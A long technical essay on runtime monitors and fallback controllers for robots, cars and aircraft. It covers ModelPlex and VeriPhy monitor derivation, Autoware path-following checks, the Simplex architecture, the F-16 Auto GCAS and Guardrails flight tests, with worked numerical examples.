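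A contract at least shows engineers what to test. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) used the method for an aircraft landing by camera and a drone flying through gates, and identified conditions that might make the system unsafe, such as a low sun. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) worked in the other direction, from the estimate to a set of possible true positions, and tested this on a real quadcopter landing on a marked pad. The main source of error in that test was a slight timing mismatch between the camera and motion-tracking measurements, not the image.

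### Statistical limits on perception error

Conformal prediction, described earlier as a way to bound the error of a learned motion model, can also supply the error bound for a contract. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite et al., 2025) combines such bounds with reachability analysis. At each step, the reachable set accounts for every error within the bound, so it contains the true state throughout the run with, for example, 95% confidence.

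The simplest way to guarantee a run of 100 steps with 95% probability is to divide the 5% chance of failure equally among the steps. Each step's limit must then hold with 99.95% probability, which requires at least 1,999 recorded runs and usually gives a very loose limit. Geng and colleagues instead divide the states into regions with separate limits, because a camera, for example, may blur only at high speed. They tested this on a simple hill-climbing car with a camera and on a small racing car with a laser scanner. In both cases, the reachable sets were smaller than with an earlier method that varied the limit over time.

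*Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader-Follower Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) makes a similar argument about robots that follow one another by camera. Their perception errors grow toward the edge of the image, so a single error limit for the whole image is needlessly cautious near the center.

A single limit can also be too lax. Suppose 90% of the recorded runs were in bright light and 10% in the dark. If the limit holds in 99% of the bright runs and 59% of the dark ones, it holds in the promised 95% of runs overall. But a robot that works only in the dark would exceed it in 41% of its runs.

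*Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes a partial remedy for changing conditions, in which the limits are widened enough to cover a given amount of change. The engineer has to assume how large the change will be, and data from before the change can't confirm that assumption. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds a separate allowance for the change robots cause themselves when they move differently under new safety margins, but this allowance doesn't cover outside changes such as a change in the weather.

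### Deliberate interference

An attacker who interferes with a sensor chooses the error. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) simulated the worst case for a barrier function, an error that always makes the machine appear farther inside the safe region than it is. The machine left the region under the ordinary filter but stayed inside under a filter with large enough allowances for error.

Deliberate interference with sensors invalidates some guarantees but not others. A proof based on a hard limit covers every error within that limit, so it still holds if an attacker can't push the error past it. A conformal limit no longer holds, because tampered readings don't come from the same conditions as the recorded runs. The one-in-a-million figure for two independent sensors also no longer applies if one person can disturb both at once. Monitors catch readings that contradict the model, but an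 attacker who knows the model can supply readings that fit it. The engineer therefore needs evidence about what an attacker can reach, which is not in the sensor's specification or test record.

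## What does a runtime monitor establish?

A theorem about a hybrid controller applies to a real machine only while the machine and its surroundings behave as the model describes. A runtime monitor can check much of this during operation. Engineers who write the checks by hand might forget one or get it slightly wrong. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) describes a method that derives the checks from the verified model and proves what follows from passing them.

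A *controller monitor* tests whether the proved model allows a command. A *plant monitor* tests whether the machine and its surroundings then moved in a way that fits the model.

### Turning a proof into a check

ModelPlex compares two successive states and tests whether the model has a run that leads from one to the other. Monitoring the safety property itself would raise an alarm only after the accident. An alarm on the invariant would also come too late, because the proof doesn't cover states in which the invariant is false.

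In dL, ⟨α⟩P means that P holds after at least one run of α. If x is the state before a control cycle and x⁺ the state after it, the condition is

⟨ctrl; plant⟩ (x = x⁺)

If this is true, what just happened is a run of the model, and the safety theorem covers all of the model's runs.

This formula contains a program with open choices and differential equations, so a computer can't evaluate it quickly enough during a control cycle. KeYmaera X therefore starts the proof in advance, using proof rules that remove the program piece by piece. What remains is arithmetic about x and x⁺, which serves as the monitor. The proof can't be finished until runtime because the truth of the formula depends on sensor readings. Whenever the readings satisfy the monitor, they complete the proof.

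The monitor formula is usually short. For a ground robot that avoids collisions, the safety proof has 3,350 steps, but the controller monitor has only 108 arithmetic, comparison and logical operators. KeYmaera X derived the monitor in about 23 seconds. Evaluating such a formula takes time proportional to its length.

### A controller monitor for the corridor robot

A controller monitor has to judge a command before the robot moves, so its formula leaves out the plant. For the corridor robot, it is

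⟨ctrl⟩ (x = x⁺ ∧ t ≤ ε)

where x stands for the distance d, the speed v and the timer t together, and v⁺ is the commanded speed. The program ctrl either tests the distance and picks a speed, or stops the robot, and then resets the timer. The proof rules simplify the formula as follows:

- The choice between driving and stopping becomes "or", because a run exists if either option has one.
- The test ?d ≥ εV becomes the condition d ≥ εV.
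- The free choice of speed becomes "some v between 0 and V equals v⁺", which is the same as 0 ≤ v⁺ ≤ V.
- The stop command becomes v⁺ = 0.
- The timer reset becomes t⁺ = 0, and since the controller does not change the distance, d⁺ = d.

This leaves the controller monitor

((d ≥ εV ∧ 0 ≤ v⁺ ≤ V) ∨ v⁺ = 0) ∧ t⁺ = 0 ∧ d⁺ = d

where ∨ means "or". The full version also requires that ε and V are not negative.

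With V = 0.5 m/s and ε = 0.2 s, εV is 0.1 m. Suppose an unverified program commands 0.4 m/s when the robot is 0.35 m from the wall. The command passes because the distance is at least 0.1 m and the speed is between 0 and 0.5 m/s. When the robot is 0.05 m from the wall, the program commands 0.3 m/s. This command fails because the distance is less than 0.1 m and the speed is not zero, so the robot stops instead. At 0.3 m/s, it could have moved 0.06 m before the next decision and hit the wall.

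A rejected command is not always dangerous. At 0.05 m, the monitor would also reject a command of 0.2 m/s, although the robot would cover at most 0.04 m. This is because the model's rule is based on the robot's top speed, whatever speed the program requests.

### Checking how the world moved

According to the model, the distance after a time t⁺ is exactly d − vt⁺. Real readings almost never match a prediction exactly, so a monitor that required this would raise constant alarms. Bohrer and colleagues use a weaker condition taken from the safety proof:

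0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε ∧ d⁺ ≥ v(ε − t⁺)

Here d⁺ is the new distance reading and t⁺ is the time since the last decision. The robot must have enough room left to continue at speed v until the end of the longest permitted cycle.

This monitor detects the 0.4-second cycle that caused a collision in the first section, but only after the collision. The robot starts 0.15 m from the wall at 0.5 m/s, so it hits the wall after 0.3 s, which is 0.1 s before the monitor runs. A plant monitor like this one can only detect motion that has already happened, whereas a controller monitor can stop a bad command before it reaches the motors.

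The weaker condition can also delay an alarm. Suppose the robot is 0.35 m from a person and drives at 0.5 m/s while the person walks toward it at 0.7 m/s. After 0.2 s the gap is 0.11 m instead of the 0.25 m that the model predicts. The reading still passes the plant monitor, which requires only d⁺ ≥ 0 at the end of a full cycle. The controller monitor then permits top speed again because the gap is still more than 0.1 m. The robot and the person collide about 0.09 s later, before the next reading. A monitor that compared the reading with the exact prediction would have raised an alarm one cycle earlier.

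### What follows from a passed check

Mitsch and Platzer prove one theorem about the cycles so far and another about the next cycle. Under the first theorem, the safety property holds at the latest reading if the starting conditions held and every cycle so far has passed a check of both command and motion. Under the second, if the invariant holds now and a new command passes the controller monitor, the verified controller could have issued that command, so the machine stays safe until the next decision provided it moves as the model describes.

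Both theorems assume that the sensor readings are correct, so a passed check does not rule out a faulty sensor. It also does not show that the next stretch of motion will fit the model, as the example with the person illustrates.

Both monitors can also miss motion between readings, such as a door swinging into the robot's path and back out. To cover such motion, an engineer has to assume a limit on how far the real motion can differ from the model. ModelPlex can then derive a *prediction monitor*, which accepts a command only if every motion within that limit preserves the invariant for the whole cycle.

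For example, suppose the corridor robot may drive up to 20% faster than commanded. At 0.11 m from the wall, the controller monitor accepts a command of 0.5 m/s, but the prediction monitor rejects it because the robot could cover 0.12 m in 0.2 s. The prediction monitor would accept 0.45 m/s, because the robot would then cover at most 0.108 m. Without a limit on how much the robot can exceed its commanded speed, no monitor can guarantee safety between readings.

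Mitsch and Platzer simulated a water tank that must not overflow, with a controller that sets the flow every 2 seconds. At 4 seconds the controller commanded too much inflow, and the controller monitor replaced the command with one that drained the tank. Between 12 and 14 seconds, the tank received extra water that was not in the model. The controller monitor could not detect this because the command was acceptable. The check of the tank's motion detected it at 14 seconds, and the tank did not overflow because the disturbance was small.

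### From a formula to machine code

ModelPlex produces formulas about real numbers. *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic* points out that a computer cannot necessarily execute such formulas. A programmer who translated them into code by hand could introduce a rounding error or other bug. VeriPhy, a set of tools by Bohrer and colleagues, automates the translation and supplies proofs for each stage.

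VeriPhy starts with a model that KeYmaera X has proved safe. It builds a program that runs the untrusted controller, checks each command, substitutes a fallback command if the check fails, and then checks the motion. KeYmaera X proves that this program is also safe. The proof for the corridor robot does not depend on how the untrusted controller works.

Next, VeriPhy replaces each real number with an interval whose ends are 32-bit integers. Every calculation rounds the lower end down and the upper end up, so the interval always contains the true value. A comparison can then be true, false or unknown. Suppose rounding leaves the threshold εV between 0.099 and 0.101 m, and the robot measures 0.100 m. Whether the robot has enough room is then unknown, so the program treats the check as failed and stops the robot. Bohrer and colleagues proved in Isabelle/HOL, a general-purpose theorem prover,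 that any comparison that is true for the intervals is also true for the real numbers.

Finally, VeriPhy writes the program in CakeML, a programming language whose compiler has been proved to produce machine code that does what the source program specifies. The chain therefore connects the theorem about the robot to the instructions its processor runs.

The team also reduced its dependence on KeYmaera X by exporting the proofs to a separate checker, which it had verified in Isabelle/HOL. The proofs have up to about 200,000 steps. The checker took 6.5 seconds to check the proof for the corridor robot.

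Several things still have to be trusted:

- The cores of Isabelle/HOL and HOL4, a second prover, with about 12,000 lines of code in total, and the translation of definitions between them.
- The software that decides statements about real arithmetic, because the separate checker accepts its results.
- A handwritten program that reads the exported proofs.
- The drivers that read the sensors and send commands to the motors.
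- The separation of memory, so that the untrusted controller can't overwrite the monitor.

The drivers are probably the easiest to get wrong, since each robot needs its own. If a distance driver returns millimeters where the program expects micrometers, the rest of the chain, though correct, will use the wrong distance.

VeriPhy also does not prove that the program finishes each cycle in time. The plant monitor measures the delay and raises an alarm if it exceeds ε. To make long delays less likely, the program cleans up its memory after every cycle instead of at unpredictable moments.

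### VeriPhy on a real robot

Bohrer and colleagues tested the result on the small wheeled robot from the first section. The robot started 75 cm from an obstacle and drove toward it at 10, 15, 20 or 25 cm/s. Its laser sensor was accurate to within 3 cm but detected an obstacle only about 94% of the time, and the theorem does not cover cases where the sensor fails to detect one.

The team used two untrusted controllers. One was correct and never triggered the controller monitor. The other was designed to speed up to 25 cm/s near the obstacle; the fallback took over about 4.6 cm from the obstacle, and the robot stopped about 2.6 cm away. When the obstacle moved away, the robot followed it, and when the obstacle approached, the robot stopped before reaching it.

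In simulation, the team added disturbances to the sensor readings and an obstacle designed to move toward the robot. The plant monitor accepted small disturbances but raised an alarm for large ones and for the obstacle. After an alarm, the proof no longer applied, so the fallback was only a best effort.

These experiments show that the verified program can run on cheap hardware without constantly stopping the robot. They are a limited test of the approach, because the robot was slow and the model has only one dimension.

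A year later, *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to vehicles that accelerate and steer. The vehicle must follow a path through a series of points, called waypoints, to within a fixed tolerance. The tolerance allows for small differences between the model and the real motion. Avoiding obstacles depends on a separate planner choosing safe waypoints. The team tested this version only in a simulator.

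### Autoware

Autoware is an open-source program for driving cars, much larger than anything VeriPhy had handled. Ishii (2026), in *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, examined the part that turns a planned path into steering and acceleration commands. Ishii adapted the waypoint model and proved two properties in KeYmaera X. The first is that the car stays within a band around the arc to its waypoint, and has an acceptable speed if it gets there. The second is that while the waypoint is ahead and the car is moving, some sequence of commands can bring the car to the waypoint at an acceptable speed.

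Ishii had to redo the 2019 proofs from scratch because recent versions of KeYmaera X lack several of the commands they used. This is a small piece of evidence that changes to the proof-checking software can force people to redo proofs even when the model is almost the same.

The proof covers the simplified model, not Autoware's code. To connect them, Ishii recorded simulated drives and checked afterward whether the car's states and commands met the model's conditions. The test used 163 driving tasks on a map of Shinjuku, Tokyo. Each task ran in both a simple simulator and AWSIM, which uses a physics engine.

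Ishii divided the recordings into overlapping windows. Each window starts at one moment and follows the car toward the waypoint it was then aiming for. Depending on the settings, this produced 2,651 to 2,817 windows for the simple simulator and 1,972 to 2,054 for AWSIM. With tolerances of 0.2 m in position and 0.8 m/s in speed, the results were:

| Result | Simple simulator | AWSIM |
|---|---|---|
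| Met all conditions and reached the target | 83.9% | 77.3% |
| Met all conditions but missed the target | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Violated a condition but reached the target | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Violated a condition and missed the target | 5.7% | 10.3% |
| Did not meet the starting conditions | 9.4% | 11.2% |

Autoware never missed the waypoint in a window that met all the conditions, with these or any other tolerances. This result is stronger than the proof alone could provide, because the theorem shows only that some sequence of commands leads to the waypoint, and Autoware might have chosen a different one.

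The theorem does not apply to the other windows, which make up about 16% of the total in the simple simulator and 23% in AWSIM. A guarantee that covers 77% of a car's windows leaves part of its journey uncovered. However many windows pass, a single serious departure from the path may be enough for a crash.

The percentages leave out some of the worst runs. Seven tasks in the simple simulator and 19 in AWSIM produced no recordings because planning or control failed. Ishii also excluded windows that did not cover the whole approach to the target. AWSIM runs tended to fail on curves with a radius of less than about 5 m, but the cause is unclear. An earlier version of the paper counted 41 AWSIM tasks as failures. Ishii reran them because the error was probably in the test setup, and the conclusions did not change.

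The result also depends on the tolerances. Ishii tried 42 combinations and judged that a position tolerance of 0.2 to 0.4 m and a speed tolerance of 0.8 m/s fit Autoware best. With a position tolerance of 0.05 m, only 63.9% of windows in the simple simulator and 43.7% in AWSIM met all the conditions and reached the target, so the evidence is much weaker for an engineer who needs 5 cm accuracy.

The check did reveal where the software departed from its settings. Autoware was supposed to limit acceleration commands to 1 m/s² in either direction, but the recordings contained values up to 2.5 m/s². Ishii set the model's limit to 1.5 m/s², which covers most of these outliers but not all. The model also assumes control steps of at most 0.03 s, the longest Ishii observed, although the settings allow 0.06 s.

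The check ran after the drives, so it could not replace a bad command, and the study did not test whether a fallback would have helped. Ishii considers the check fast enough to run during driving but left running it that way to future work. The drives were also simulated, so they can't show how often real tires, sensors and roads violate the conditions. The link between the proof and Autoware relies on a standard simplified model of a car's motion, which the simple simulator also uses. AWSIM is a harder test because its physics are more detailed. The proved properties concern following a path, so a car that passes every check could still follow a bad path into another car.

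### Changing commands between readings

A controller monitor accepts or replaces a command when the controller issues it. *Runtime enforcement* is broader because the software can also delay a command or insert a new one. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues, 2026) presents an enforcer, a program that uses a hybrid model after each reading to predict when the machine will reach a limit. The enforcer acts at that time instead of waiting for the next reading.

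They tested it on a simulated cruise control system that reads its sensors once a second. The car starts at 10 m/s, 95 m behind a car that drives at a constant 50 km/h. It must stay more than 10 m behind, but a faulty controller keeps accelerating and eventually violates this limit. The enforcer intervened four times:

- It delayed an acceleration command from 1.0 to 1.29 s, when the gap reached 100 m.
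- It inserted a command to hold the speed at 5.22 s, when the gap fell below 100 m again.
- It suppressed another acceleration command at 9.0 s.
- It inserted a command to slow down at 10.67 s, when the gap fell below 70 m.

After 15 seconds the gap was still about 56 m. The enforcer took an average of 4.67 milliseconds per command, a small fraction of the one-second cycle.

This partly solves the problem of motion between readings, but only to the extent that the prediction is correct. If the car in front brakes just after a reading, the enforcer can't detect it until the next one. An enforcer also can't exist for a safety property unless the machine has, in every acceptable state, some command that keeps the state acceptable. A car that is already too close to stop has no such command. The method works only for types of hybrid systems whose reachable states a computer can calculate, and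 Sarwar and colleagues have not yet tried it on physical hardware.

### False alarms

An enforcer is supposed to leave safe commands alone, but "safe" here means allowed by its model. Sarwar and colleagues' enforcer delayed the first acceleration by 0.29 s when the gap was almost 99 m and growing, though accelerating immediately would have been harmless. It did so because the model's designers had allowed acceleration only at gaps above 100 m, to keep the car far from the 10 m limit.

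False alarms can be frequent even when few checks cause them. If a robot runs ten checks a second and one in 10,000 raises a false alarm, it will have one about every 17 minutes. Each can interrupt the robot's work, and an unnecessary stop may be dangerous, for example on a highway.

Some false alarms arise from problems in transmitting data to the monitor. Logan (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification*, notes that messages from the Mars Science Laboratory sometimes arrive out of order, and that lost data from drones can cause false readings. As a result, engineers have had to adjust drone monitors by hand. Logan proposes a logic for working out what a monitor can establish from unreliable messages.

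Other alarms come from a model that is too exact. Mitsch and Platzer recommend including the expected errors of clocks, sensors and actuators in the model, so that only larger deviations raise an alarm. The safety proof then has to cover these errors, which usually requires more cautious commands. In the water tank, for example, the controller has to leave room for measurement error and for a valve that lets in more water than commanded. If alarms are still frequent, Mitsch and Platzer see this as a sign that the model needs revision.

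The controller can also violate the model's assumptions. In Bohrer and colleagues' waypoint simulations, more aggressive controllers did so more often. An engineer may therefore have to choose between a faster vehicle and one that the theorem covers more of the time.

In Ishii's results, the share of false alarms depends on what counts as success. With tolerances of 0.2 m and 0.8 m/s in the simple simulator, the car still reached its target in about one in six of the windows that violated a condition. When Ishii raised the speed tolerance to 3.2 m/s, this rose to three in four. The target had become much easier to reach, while the share of windows with violations barely changed, from 6.8% to 6.0%.

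## What can a machine do when its monitor raises an alarm?

A monitor protects a machine only if the machine still has a safe response when the alarm comes. When the monitor rejects the corridor robot's command, the robot stops, which is usually enough to avoid danger. But an F-16 in a dive can't stop, and even a robot may already be too close to the wall to stop in time.

### The Simplex architecture

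Engineers usually prepare that response in advance. The best-known arrangement is the Simplex architecture, which Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace to a 1998 paper by Seto and colleagues. It has three components:

- The *main controller* does the machine's actual job. Nobody has verified it, and it may be a neural network, a complicated program or a human pilot.
- The *fallback controller* is simple and trusted. It does nothing except keep the machine safe, for example by braking.
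- The *switch* relies on a monitor to decide which of the two controls the machine.

The engineer has to show that the fallback controller keeps the machine safe when it takes over in any state in a set R, and that the switch always hands over control before the state leaves R. The machine then stays safe whatever the main controller commands. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) points out that this proof gets no harder as the main controller grows more complicated, and that a new version of the main controller needs no new proof.

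### States from which the machine can still recover

Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car satisfies the safety property because it has not hit anything, but to stop in time it would have to brake at about 167 times the acceleration of gravity. The *recoverable states*, which form the set R, are those in which the fallback controller can still prevent the accident. For a car moving at speed v that brakes at rate b, these are the states in which it is at least v²/(2b) from the wall, the same region that the barrier function defined for the ground robot.

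The set of recoverable states, R, depends on the fallback controller as well as on the machine. A car that can only brake has fewer recoverable states than one that can also swerve, and worn brakes shrink the set further.

The switch has to happen before the machine reaches the edge of R, because the monitor and brakes take time to respond. A car that is moving at 25 m/s (90 km/h) and brakes at 7 m/s² needs 44.6 m to stop. If the monitor runs every 0.1 s and the brakes take 0.2 s to work, the car can travel another 7.5 m before slowing. The monitor must therefore switch at the first reading below 52.1 m from the wall. If it waits for a reading below 44.6 m, the car may hit the wall at about 10 m/s.

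Switching much earlier is safe but takes control away from the main controller when nothing is wrong. The engineer also has to decide when to give control back. If the main controller regains control as soon as the state is a little inside R, it may drive the state back to the edge, causing the machine to switch repeatedly between the two controllers. Many designs avoid this by letting the fallback controller finish its maneuver first.

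### Simulating the way out

R has a formula for a car and a wall, but nobody can write one down for an aircraft over mountains, so the computer tests the current state instead. It simulates the fallback maneuver for the next T seconds and checks that the machine violates no limit on the way and ends in a *backup set*, a small set of states where it can safely stay as long as necessary. The backup set may consist of standing still in a clear place for a ground vehicle, circling at a safe height for an airplane, or staying in a safe orbit for a spacecraft.

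This method needs only a proof about the small backup set. But its answer can be wrong if the simulation is inaccurate, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that the prediction becomes more sensitive to noise as the maneuver gets longer. The computer also checks only separate points along the path, so strictly speaking the check doesn't prove that the machine stays within its limits between them.

In some designs, the fallback controller needs no verification. The computer accepts a new command only after its simulation finds a safe path out of the state the command would lead to, and it stores that path. If the next simulation fails to find one, the machine follows the stored path. The guarantee then depends on the machine's ability to follow it.

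Several fallback maneuvers are better than one, because a state is recoverable if any of them works. An airplane in a narrow valley may be unable to climb over the ridge ahead but still able to turn around. A system that prevents collisions between fighter aircraft considers nine maneuvers. A popular rule is to wait until only one maneuver still works and then carry it out.

### Auto GCAS

In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness during a hard turn in an F-16 over Arizona. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. Then the aircraft rolled upright by itself, pulled up and leveled off less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

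The software responsible was the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, which the US Air Force has used since 2014. It is a Simplex architecture with a human as the main controller. It continuously predicts the path the aircraft would take in a recovery and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. When that path is about to come within a safety buffer of the ground, the software rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the acceleration of gravity. It returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

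Shapiro, in *Point of Recovery*, gives the system's three design requirements in order of priority:

1. Do no harm. The system must not make the aircraft uncontrollable or exceed what the aircraft or pilot can withstand.
2. Do not interfere. Pilots must still be able to fly low, fight and fly in close formation.
3. Prevent collisions.

Auto GCAS, a collision avoidance system, ranks preventing collisions last among its priorities, so it doesn't act during landing or aerial refueling, at speeds too low for the maneuver, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed. A faulty navigation unit, for instance, could otherwise make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull toward the ground. The pilot can also interrupt a recovery or turn the whole system off.

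Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to pilots' acceptance of the system. In a psychological study, one pilot said that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off, leaving them unprotected. By contrast, an elevator door should reopen whenever it might have touched someone, because a false alarm only delays passengers by a few seconds.

### When is an intervention a nuisance?

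In a 1995 study of how late the system should act, pilots flew toward the ground at various speeds and angles and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the designers decided that an automatic recovery is not a nuisance if it begins less than 1.5 seconds before the point where a recovery would leave the aircraft just scraping the ground, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up by then.

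This window is narrow. In a rough calculation, an aircraft diving at 45 degrees and 250 m/s with its wings level loses about 450 m of height during a 5 g pull-up. It descends at 177 m/s, so it drops another 265 m in 1.5 seconds. The recovery must therefore begin above about 450 m to work and below about 715 m to avoid annoying the pilot. If the aircraft first has to roll upright, each second of rolling raises both heights by up to 177 m.

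Pilots can choose between a normal setting and one with smaller buffers, which allows lower flying but offers less protection.

### How many pilots has it saved?

By the latest count, Auto GCAS has saved 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division gave these figures as a minimum when she announced that Israel's F-16s would get the system, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The same figures appear on Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* page and in Castrejon's *AFRL researcher impacts community with runtime assurance*, an article from the Air Force Research Laboratory. In 2016, the Air Force expected the system to save 10 lives over the remaining service life of its F-16s, a forecast it has already exceeded.

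The count leaves out the F-22, because official bodies disagree on its number of saves. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes three incidents. The Air Force Safety Center counts all three as saves, but Lockheed Martin, following a separate Defense Department analysis, counts only one. In one of the disputed cases, the software sounded an alert and the pilot recovered the aircraft himself. Whether he would have crashed without the alert is a matter of judgment.

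A count of saves also leaves out crashes the system failed to prevent and recoveries nobody needed. The program stalled in the 1990s. When the Air Force physician Pete Mapes reviewed it in 2003, he found a similar gap in the earlier analysis, which had left out how many hours pilots had flown. After including those hours, he concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft happened because pilots reacted too late or could not react at all. According to Lockheed Martin, flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

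Before the Air Force adopted the system, testers recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries in 103 flights without a failure. If those recoveries were a fair sample of real emergencies, we could be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 560 recoveries fails. That is a very good failure rate for a system that acts only when a pilot is otherwise likely to die. Aviation Week reported in 2026 that the Navy will add the system to two more types of aircraft.

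### Approving the monitor instead of the controller

Auto GCAS protects against the mistakes of human pilots, whom regulators already license. An unverified computer program that flies an aircraft has no such license, but ASTM International's standard F3269 gives developers a way to get the aircraft approved. The first edition came out in 2017 for unmanned aircraft, and a second followed in 2021. Nagarajan and colleagues, including staff from the FAA, Boeing and the German Aerospace Center, helped write the second edition.

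The standard describes a Simplex architecture with an explicit check on incoming data. It calls the unverified program the *complex function* and surrounds it with four kinds of trusted component: an input manager that checks the data, a safety monitor that checks for misbehavior, one or more recovery functions that keep the aircraft safe, and a switch that selects the output.

Its central rule, on *coverage*, is that at every point in the complex function's range of operation, the aircraft must have a monitor that can detect misbehavior and a recovery function that can deal with it. Where either is missing, the designer must add it or forbid operation. For example, a drone might be able to fly at 30 m/s, but if its only recovery function is an emergency landing that works up to 20 m/s, it may not fly faster than that.

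With this approach, the monitor, the switch and the recovery function need the same level of assurance that the complex function would have needed, but they are much easier to approve. Aviation software standards require evidence of how each part of a program meets its requirements. An engineer can supply this evidence for a monitor that compares a height with a limit, and can test or prove every case, but nobody can do this for a neural network with millions of learned numbers.

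Testing can't fill the gap either. Commercial aviation requires that catastrophic failures occur less than once in a billion flight hours, and a single aircraft flying nonstop would need about 114,000 years to fly that many hours.

The standard also aims to let developers change the complex function after approval with as little new certification work as possible. They can also use commercial components whose source code they don't have.

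Hobbs and colleagues caution that designers still need some confidence in the main controller, even with such a monitor. If the main controller makes a dangerous mistake once in 100 hours and the fallback fails once in 1,000 attempts, the aircraft crashes about once in 100,000 hours, which is 10,000 times too often for a passenger aircraft. The coverage rule also applies only to kinds of misbehavior the designer thought of.

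### Guardrails on a modified F-16

A switch takes all control away from the pilot at once. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a gentler method called Guardrails, which the team tested in September 2024 on the X-62A VISTA, an F-16 modified for testing flight software. The team says this was the first use of a control barrier function on a full-scale airplane.

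Guardrails relies on a backup maneuver, a 180-degree turn at constant height. The computer repeatedly simulates this turn from the aircraft's current state and works out h, the smallest margin to any limit along the way. If h is positive, the aircraft can still turn away without crossing a limit. The command that the aircraft receives is a mixture:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, where λ = e^(−βh)

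Here β (beta) is a positive number that sets how close the aircraft can get to a limit before the backup maneuver has much influence. If the pilot rolls toward a forbidden area at 40 degrees per second, the backup maneuver calls for 10 degrees per second the other way, and β is 0.5, the result is:

| Margin h | Backup's share λ | Resulting roll per second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 39.7° toward the area |
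| 2 | 0.37 | 21.6° toward the area |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 5.2° away from it |
| 0 | 1 | 10° away from it |

A mixture of two safe commands is not always safe. If one controller steers left around a tree and the other steers right, the average goes into the tree. The proof still holds because the backup maneuver gets full control as h approaches zero, and from there it can always finish the turn within the limits. The method also avoids calculating how h changes with each part of the state. Ordinary barrier functions require this calculation, which takes a lot of computation for an aircraft.

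### What the flight tests found

The team flew 14 test points in five flights and reported that Guardrails passed all of them. The pilots had instructions to break the limits. In one test, the aircraft had to stay between 18,700 and 22,700 feet, and the pilot tried to fly above that range and then below it. In another, the pilot rolled hard toward a forbidden area for about 25 seconds while Guardrails kept the aircraft parallel to the area's boundary. The longest test combined several limits, and the pilot repeatedly tried to break them for ten minutes. The aircraft never crossed the height limits or the boundary.

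When the pilot pulled hard on the stick, the measured load factor, the number of g that the pilot feels, exceeded the allowed range of 0.2 to 4 g by a fraction of a g. Guardrails had never commanded more than 4 g, but the aircraft overshot the commanded value. In Guardrails' model, the load factor approaches that value smoothly and never passes it. The team suggests a safety margin or a more detailed model of the aircraft's response.

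The excess was harmless here because an F-16 can turn at nearly 9 g, but the paper's claim that Guardrails satisfied the prescribed constraints in all tests is too strong. The theorem applies to the model, which was slightly wrong about the quantity the limit was meant to control. An error of the same size would matter more if the limit were close to what the wings can bear.

The simple model and the blending caused other problems in flight. When the pilot pushed against the height limits, the aircraft bobbed up and down because control kept shifting between pilot and backup. Near the floor, Guardrails intervened earlier than necessary. In some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly, and no limit prevented this because the model treats speed as something Guardrails does not control. The team proposes limits on the aircraft's pitch and on the angle at which the wings meet the air.

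The paper presents Guardrails as a system for AI pilots too, but all the tests supervised a human pilot. The theorem allows for either, but a program can change its commands much faster than a person can move a stick, which might worsen the mismatch between the model and the real aircraft. The authors have reason to be optimistic about wider use, since Singletary runs a company that develops such safety software.

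AI agents fly the X-62 aircraft. Lockheed Martin (2026) reports that its engineers needed only three months to integrate its agents with the aircraft and test them on the ground. Castrejon describes the aircraft's existing protection, which restricts new software to a reduced range of speeds and other limits and hands control to a human if the software exceeds them. The last fallback is therefore a human pilot, and few robots have an equivalent.

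### Machines that cannot simply stop

Many safety arguments assume that a machine can always stop. A quadcopter comes close, because it can hover. Singletary and colleagues describe a test in which one flew at over 100 km/h toward a virtual wall and stopped before crossing it. For other machines, stopping is impossible or creates a new danger:

| Machine | Possible fallback | What it still needs |
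|---|---|---|
| Robot arm on a fixed base | Brake and hold its position | Working brakes |
| Quadcopter | Hover, then land | Battery power and a clear landing place |
| Airplane | Climb or circle | Engine power and room to turn |
| Car in fast traffic | Slow down and pull onto the shoulder | Steering, sensors and a free shoulder |
| Walking robot | Step to a halt, then crouch | Power, balance and a place to put its foot |

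A car that stops in a highway lane may avoid the obstacle ahead, but it becomes an obstacle to the cars behind it. With the values that Koopman and colleagues used, a car behind it at 90 km/h needs 72 m to react and stop. If a bend hides the stopped car until the other driver is 50 m away, the fallback has caused a crash.

For some aircraft, even the best fallback means losing the machine. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a German study of unmanned cargo aircraft that fly low over thinly populated land. If one leaves its permitted area, the monitor ends the flight before the aircraft can reach a town. The safety property requires only that nobody on the ground gets hurt, so losing the aircraft doesn't violate it.

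A walking robot is harder still, because it is always partly falling. In a common simplified model, a robot moving at speed v, with its center of mass at height z, can come to rest by putting its foot v√(z/g) ahead of its center of mass. At 1.5 m/s and a height of 0.9 m, this is about 45 cm. If a step that long would land on a toy, a stair edge or someone's foot, the robot can't stop in one step. Its recoverable states therefore depend on the floor as well as its speed. If it topples, it can hurt someone. The top of a rigid 1.7 m pole that falls over hits the floor at about 7 m/s.

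### Rules for robots

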